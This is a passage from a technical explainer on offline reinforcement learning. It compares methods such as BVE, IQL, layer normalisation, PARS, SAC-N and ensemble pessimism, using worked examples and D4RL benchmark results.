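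A variant called EDAC needs fewer critics because it penalises critics whose estimates rise and fall together as the action changes. The estimates must still be similar on recorded actions, where the critics share the same targets, but they spread out further away, which lowers the minimum.

### Leaving unseen actions out of the targets

Gulcehre and colleagues' behaviour value estimation (BVE) uses the recorded next action in its targets and maximises over actions only after training, when the policy acts.

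Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also trains only on recorded actions, but it aims for the value of the better ones. It fits a second function, V(s), to the Q-values of the recorded actions and uses the target

y = r + γ V(s')

The loss for V is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and V(s), weighted by τ if Q is higher and by 1 − τ if V is higher. With τ = 0.5, V is the average Q-value of the recorded actions, and it approaches the highest of those Q-values as τ approaches 1.

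Suppose a robot can go left or right, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9. On the left, the behaviour policy takes an action worth 10 in 20% of the records and an action worth 0 in the rest. On the right, it always gets 5. The best policy goes left, for a value of 9. BVE values left at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and right at 4.5, so its policy goes right. IQL with τ = 0.9 gives the state on the left a value of 6.92, which makes going left worth 6.23, so its policy correctly goes left.

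*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) describes the same limitation in another one-step method, which estimates each action's value as if past behaviour will continue afterwards. Choosing actions this way in every new state can still combine good actions from different runs and outperform every run in the dataset. But the method can't reliably find plans in which an action helps only if the next action is also better than usual.

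Neither kind of target corrects the estimates for unseen actions, which matters when BVE finally maximises. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a ranking penalty for every other action aᵢ in a recorded state,

max( Q(s, aᵢ) − Q(s, a) + ν, 0 )²

where ν is a small margin. The penalty counts for more in successful episodes, because frequent actions in poor episodes don't deserve a high rank. IQL avoids the problem differently, by training its final policy with advantage-weighted regression, which only imitates recorded actions.

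### Changing how the network extrapolates

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do the outputs of 100, 200 and 300 that a distant action might produce. Large activations therefore no longer produce large estimates by themselves. Normalisation also weakens the link between recorded and distant actions that drives self-excitation.

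In 2023, Yue and colleagues compared layer normalisation with four other common techniques, using TD3 on walker2d-medium-expert. Weight normalisation also restrained the divergence of Q-values, but weight decay and dropout, two standard defences against overfitting, did not. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from a whole batch of examples, made the Q-values swing widely.

Layer normalisation limits the value estimates but doesn't make them decrease for actions outside the data, so the policy's actions can still end up at the edge of the allowed range. PARS, a 2025 method from *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling*, adds two changes to deal with this.

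PARS multiplies every reward by a constant c, up to 1,000 in some tests. The idea is that the network must distinguish more finely between inputs to fit larger outputs. A staircase with five equal steps can follow y = x from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.2, but following y = 5x equally closely takes 25 steps. Training on recorded actions then raises the estimates for distant actions less, because the network treats the two as less alike. This works only with layer normalisation, since the network could otherwise scale up its internal inputs instead of learning finer distinctions.

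PARS also trains the critic to give very low values to actions that the body cannot perform. The penalty is

( Q(s, a) − Q_min )², with Q_min = c r_min / (1 − γ)

where r_min is the lowest reward. If the allowed forces lie between −1 and 1, the sampled actions might lie between 100 and 200, or between 1,000 and 2,000, in either direction. No true value contradicts these low estimates, but the critic's output now has to fall somewhere beyond the data. Sampling closer to the allowed range led to worse policies, probably because the penalty then affected feasible actions too.

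These are the average scores on the full D4RL datasets. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Adroit uses a simulated robot hand.

| Method | AntMaze | Adroit | MuJoCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| SAC-N | 0.0 | 22.0 | 76.3 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

SAC-N did very well on MuJoCo and failed every AntMaze task, so success in one family of tasks is weak evidence of success in another. PARS also includes a cloning term and an ensemble of 4 or 10 critics, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

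In a further test, reward scaling with layer normalisation raised IQL's score on one large maze from 45.4 to 60.4, and adding the penalty on impossible actions raised it only to 60.6. IQL's training never uses the values of unseen actions, so the penalty had little to correct. The gain from scaling suggests that it also improves the estimates for recorded actions.

### Why pessimism can work with incomplete data

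A method that simply maximises its estimates is safe only if no policy has a large overestimate, as the regret bound of Buckman and colleagues showed. Their 2020 paper also proves that pessimism removes this requirement. Suppose the method subtracts α times the uncertainty from each estimate, with α between 0 and 1. Then, with high probability,

lost return ≤ inf ( [v* − v(π)] + (1 + α) μ(π) ) + (1 − α) sup μ(π)

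Setting α = 0 gives the earlier bound for naive methods, where μ(π) is the uncertainty of a policy's estimated return. Setting α = 1 removes the supremum, because subtracting the full uncertainty turns every estimate into a lower limit on the true value, so no policy looks better than it is. The data then need to support only one good policy. But that policy's uncertainty counts twice, because its estimate may be too low by chance and the penalty lowers it further.

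In the earlier problem, one good action has 10,000 records and 999 bad actions have one record each. With δ = 0.05, the statistical inequality that Buckman and colleagues use gives the good action an uncertainty of about 0.023 and each bad action the maximum of 1. The good action's lower limit is about 0.99 − 0.023 = 0.967, while that of a bad action with one lucky record is 1 − 1 = 0. Full pessimism therefore picks the good action, and the bound on the lost reward falls from 1.023, which guarantees nothing, to 0.046. Even α = 0.02 would be enough here, since the good action would score 0.9895 and the lucky ones 0.98.

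By the same reasoning, pessimism should work better than imitation when a dataset mixes a few expert episodes with many random ones. Imitation copies the random actions too. A pessimistic method that accounts for uncertainty should behave much as it would with the expert episodes alone.

### The cost of too much caution

The guarantee needs a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as records accumulate. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues knew of no such measure for neural networks, so practical methods penalised distance from the recorded behaviour instead. They show that this penalty amounts to treating every state-action pair as completely unknown. For that reason, it kept the policy below the best possible return in their gridworld test even when data were plentiful. Their version of the method becomes pure imitation once the penalty weight α reaches 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

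In the single-force example, suppose unlimited data have made the critic perfect, but α in TD3+BC is still 0.1. The actor chooses a force of about 0.11 instead of 0.25, for a value of 7.35 instead of 7.5. The difference in value is small here, but it would be larger if the best action were further from the average recorded action.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, trained TD3+BC on a million transitions from a double-pendulum balancing task with a one-dimensional action. For the two most common states, they compared the critic's Q-values across the whole range of actions with discounted returns from simulation. The best actions lay in a gap between recorded actions in one state and just outside the recorded range in the other, and TD3+BC misjudged the values in both regions. Yao and colleagues blame overly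 tight constraints, which can leave good unseen actions undervalued.

One remedy adds a little noise to each recorded action and trains the value estimate for the altered action towards the estimate for the original. This can correct both overestimates and underestimates if nearby actions have similar values. The method averaged 70.7 on 12 MuJoCo datasets, compared with 58.2 for TD3+BC.

On the same task, a constraint can be too weak at one setting and too strong at another. Yue and colleagues varied the cloning weight in Diffusion-QL, a method with a more flexible policy, on a large AntMaze dataset. With a weight of 0.5, the policy did reasonably well until its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With a weight of 10, it copied the poor behaviour in the data so closely that it never got out of the maze. Adding layer normalisation at the lower weight kept the values stable and preserved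 the policy's good score. In this case, much of the constraint had been making up for the network's poor extrapolation.

Buckman and colleagues expected better uncertainty estimates to make penalties on distance from the behavior policy unnecessary. That has not happened on D4RL, where SAC-N fails on the maze tasks and PARS still uses a behavior-cloning term.

### What happens with 1% of the data

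The clearest test of these remedies with little data is still a 2023 experiment by Yue and colleagues, in which constrained and conservative methods also diverged when trained on small subsets of D4RL. With 1% of the transitions, layer normalisation raised CQL's total score over nine tasks from about 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. With all the data, it changed the scores only slightly.

The gains are large, but a total of 300 points averages only 33 per task, far below the scores on the full data. Layer normalisation can stop the values from diverging, but it cannot supply the missing transitions.

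Yue and colleagues cut the data at random, which probably explains why the other remedies were not enough on their own. TD3+BC's cloning term and CQL's penalty apply directly in states where the dataset records an action. Targets use the value of the next state, which rarely has a recorded action after a random cut. When it has none, the cloning term and the penalty affect its value only through generalisation from similar states. Layer normalisation is part of the critic, so it affects every estimate, including those for states with no recorded action.

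More recent work also finds that regularising the network helps when data are scarce. *Sparse-Reg* (2025) reports that offline algorithms overfit small datasets in continuous control, and that they perform better when the network is encouraged to be sparse, with many weights at zero. *Less is More* (2026) tests a method that includes a limit on how sharply the critic responds to changes in its input. On D4RL tasks with at most 10,000 transitions, the method averaged 58.1, ahead of strong earlier methods for small datasets. The tasks included reduced locomotion data and small sets of human demonstrations, so this average isn't directly comparable with the 33 points for CQL. Both papers support the idea that the network matters, but scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from lower overestimates.

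The evidence for restricted targets is more direct, because the 2021 Atari tests of BVE measured overestimation itself. In those tests, when data were scarce, removing repeated maximisation helped more than adding the ranking penalty to Double DQN.

### Better ensembles on small datasets

SAC-N's estimate of a policy's value can be lower than the estimate from any of its critics. Suppose one critic assigns two actions values of 8 and 4, another assigns them 4 and 8, and the policy picks each action half the time. Each critic's estimate for the policy is 6. But SAC-N takes the lowest value for each action separately, so its estimate is 4.

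Chenreddy and Delage replace these separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of values, then use the combination that is worst for the policy. One version of the set contains the critics' own combinations and all weighted averages of them, and its worst case in this example is 6. Another is an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the critics' combinations, so a few extreme critics can't determine the result.

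The tests used behaviour policies that ranged from risk-seeking to risk-averse, all with 10% random actions. The table gives average returns on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal or reference policy scores 100.

| Task | Transitions | SAC-N | Ellipsoid | Behaviour policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Replacement | 10 per state | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| Machine Replacement | 100 per state | 97 | 95 | 93 |
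| RiverSwim | 10 per state | 47 | 60 | 5 |
| RiverSwim | 100 per state | 96 | 98 | 5 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| CartPole | 10,000 | 96 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander | 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 89 |

The ellipsoid, a more sophisticated treatment of uncertainty, did better than SAC-N on all the smallest datasets, and its advantage mostly shrank as the datasets grew. But on the smallest Machine Replacement and CartPole datasets (1,000 transitions for CartPole), both learned policies did worse than the policy that collected the data.

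### How far can we trust the critics' disagreement?

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that critics' value estimates differ most where data are scarce. To reduce the computation an ensemble requires, it replaces the separate critics with a single network that has multiple inputs and outputs.

The scale of disagreement between critics depends on the task, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes. A spread of 5 is alarming if returns are around 10 but trivial if they are around 1,000. *UNIQ* adjusts for this with conformal calibration, a statistical technique that sets the width of uncertainty ranges from errors on held-out data. However, if those data come from the same behaviour policy as the training data, they contain few of the actions whose uncertainty matters most.

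Disagreement between critics can also influence which actions the targets use. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) defines a lower confidence bound on an action's value as the average of two critics' estimates minus β times half their difference. The method shifts the actor's chosen action slightly in the direction that raises this bound, then uses the shifted action in the target. Zhang and colleagues report that this improves both TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL on D4RL.

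With β = 1, the setting used in every test, the bound equals the lower of the two estimates. TD3 already uses this pessimistic value, so the new element is the step. The step leads back towards the data if the critics' disagreement grows quickly with distance, but further away if both critics wrongly predict rising values in the same direction.

*Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead intervenes when the policy runs, switching between a reinforcement learning policy and one cloned from the recorded behaviour. It relies less on the learned policy in states where the critics disagree, and more on it when the recorded behaviour is diverse. Because the method doesn't change the training targets, it can prevent a bad action from being used but doesn't make the critic more accurate.

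### One improvement step or several?

BVE improves on the behaviour policy once, while TD3+BC and CQL keep updating the policy and the values that depend on it. Repeated improvement can find better plans, as in the example with the left and right turns, but it can also accumulate more errors.

On the standard locomotion tasks, repeated policy improvement may gain little. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two versions of one method, and they scored similarly. In one, the critic estimates the value of the behaviour policy, and in the other, that of the learned policy. One explanation in the paper is that the recorded trajectories are better than researchers had assumed, which would leave less room for repeated improvement.

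Choi and colleagues studied a different kind of repetition, in which several actors learn from one critic. The first actor stays close to the recorded actions, the second stays close to the first, and so on. Only the last actor runs in the environment. With four actors and a total weight of α on the critic, each actor uses a weight of α/4. The table gives average scores on nine D4RL locomotion tasks.

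| Total α | One actor (TD3+BC) | Two actors | Three actors | Four actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Above 3, up to 20 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| Above 20, up to 80 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

The number of actors made little difference with strong constraints. With weaker ones, a chain of four actors did much better than TD3+BC, though no number of actors worked well at the highest weights.

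Shifting the reference point gradually, in several small steps instead of one large one, doesn't explain the gain. In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues kept all the later actors close to the first actor instead of to their immediate predecessors. This did slightly better on average, by 0.73 points.

A more likely explanation is that the first actor supplies the actions for the critic's targets. In a separate test, the first actor stayed closer to the recorded next actions than TD3+BC's actor did, while the last actor moved further away. The chain can therefore keep its targets close to the data while its final policy departs further from it. This explanation remains an inference, because Choi and colleagues did not establish that the chain's critic was more accurate.

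Extra steps can also do harm. When Choi and colleagues used IQL's critic, whose targets don't depend on the actor, a single actor trained by weighted imitation did well on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but longer chains with the same total weight collapsed.

### Settings chosen with rollouts

Many of these comparisons use rollouts to choose the settings, which a real offline user may not be able to do. PARS allows tuning over about ten combinations of settings, as several earlier methods do, although a single combination also works well on AntMaze. Choi and colleagues ran policies over a wide range of α values and could identify the useful values only from the resulting returns. Buckman and colleagues point out that offline learning does not allow tuning the strength of a distance penalty in this way.

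Choosing the best of several scores also brings back the optimizer's curse. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

Choosing the best checkpoint can also hide instability. On AntMaze, Yue and colleagues found that Diffusion-QL averaged 75.4 when they took the best score from each training run, but only 29.6 over the last ten checkpoints. With layer normalisation and a weaker constraint, the figures were 87.4 and 80.8. The improvement was about 12 points for someone who could test every checkpoint and 51 for someone who had to use the final policy.

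Gulcehre and colleagues used a more realistic procedure, tuning the weight of their ranking penalty on nine Atari games and keeping that value for the other games and tasks. Someone with a simulator that resembles the real task could do something similar.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the same algorithms can rank in sharply different orders on different benchmark subsets, even when the subsets are about as large as established test suites. PARS's one-point lead over SAC-N on MuJoCo is therefore weak evidence that it is better there, but its lead on AntMaze is much more convincing.

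### When to clone and when to collect different data

If the behaviour policy is already good and the dataset is small or narrow, behavioural cloning is often the better choice. In a 2021 test on a DeepMind Lab task, Gulcehre and colleagues collected data from a trained agent, both without added noise and with 25% random actions. On the data without added noise, cloning beat every offline reinforcement learning method. Results on the small CartPole datasets suggest the same, although a clone trained on 1,000 transitions may not fully match the policy it copies.

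Cloning makes less sense when the recorded behaviour is poor. In RiverSwim, the behaviour policy scored 5, but the ellipsoid method reached 60 with ten transitions per state. A compromise is to clone only the better episodes. On Atari, Gulcehre and colleagues found that cloning episodes with above-average returns worked much better than cloning everything, but considerably worse than BVE.

More varied data can help more than a change of algorithm. When 25% of the actions in the DeepMind Lab data were random, cloning got worse because it copied the mistakes. BVE and R2D2 (the standard agent without an offline correction) improved because the data gave their critics examples of mistakes, while CQL stayed about the same. BVE with the ranking penalty matched what cloning had achieved on the expert data.

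Deliberately chosen actions can sometimes fill the gaps better than random ones. In the Machine Replacement task, an operator has to decide when to replace a machine that is wearing out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very large dataset may contain almost nothing about running it for longer. A pessimistic algorithm will then favour early replacement whether or not that is the best policy. If the operator can tolerate occasional breakdowns, a few records of machines left running longer would be more useful than thousands more records of early replacement.
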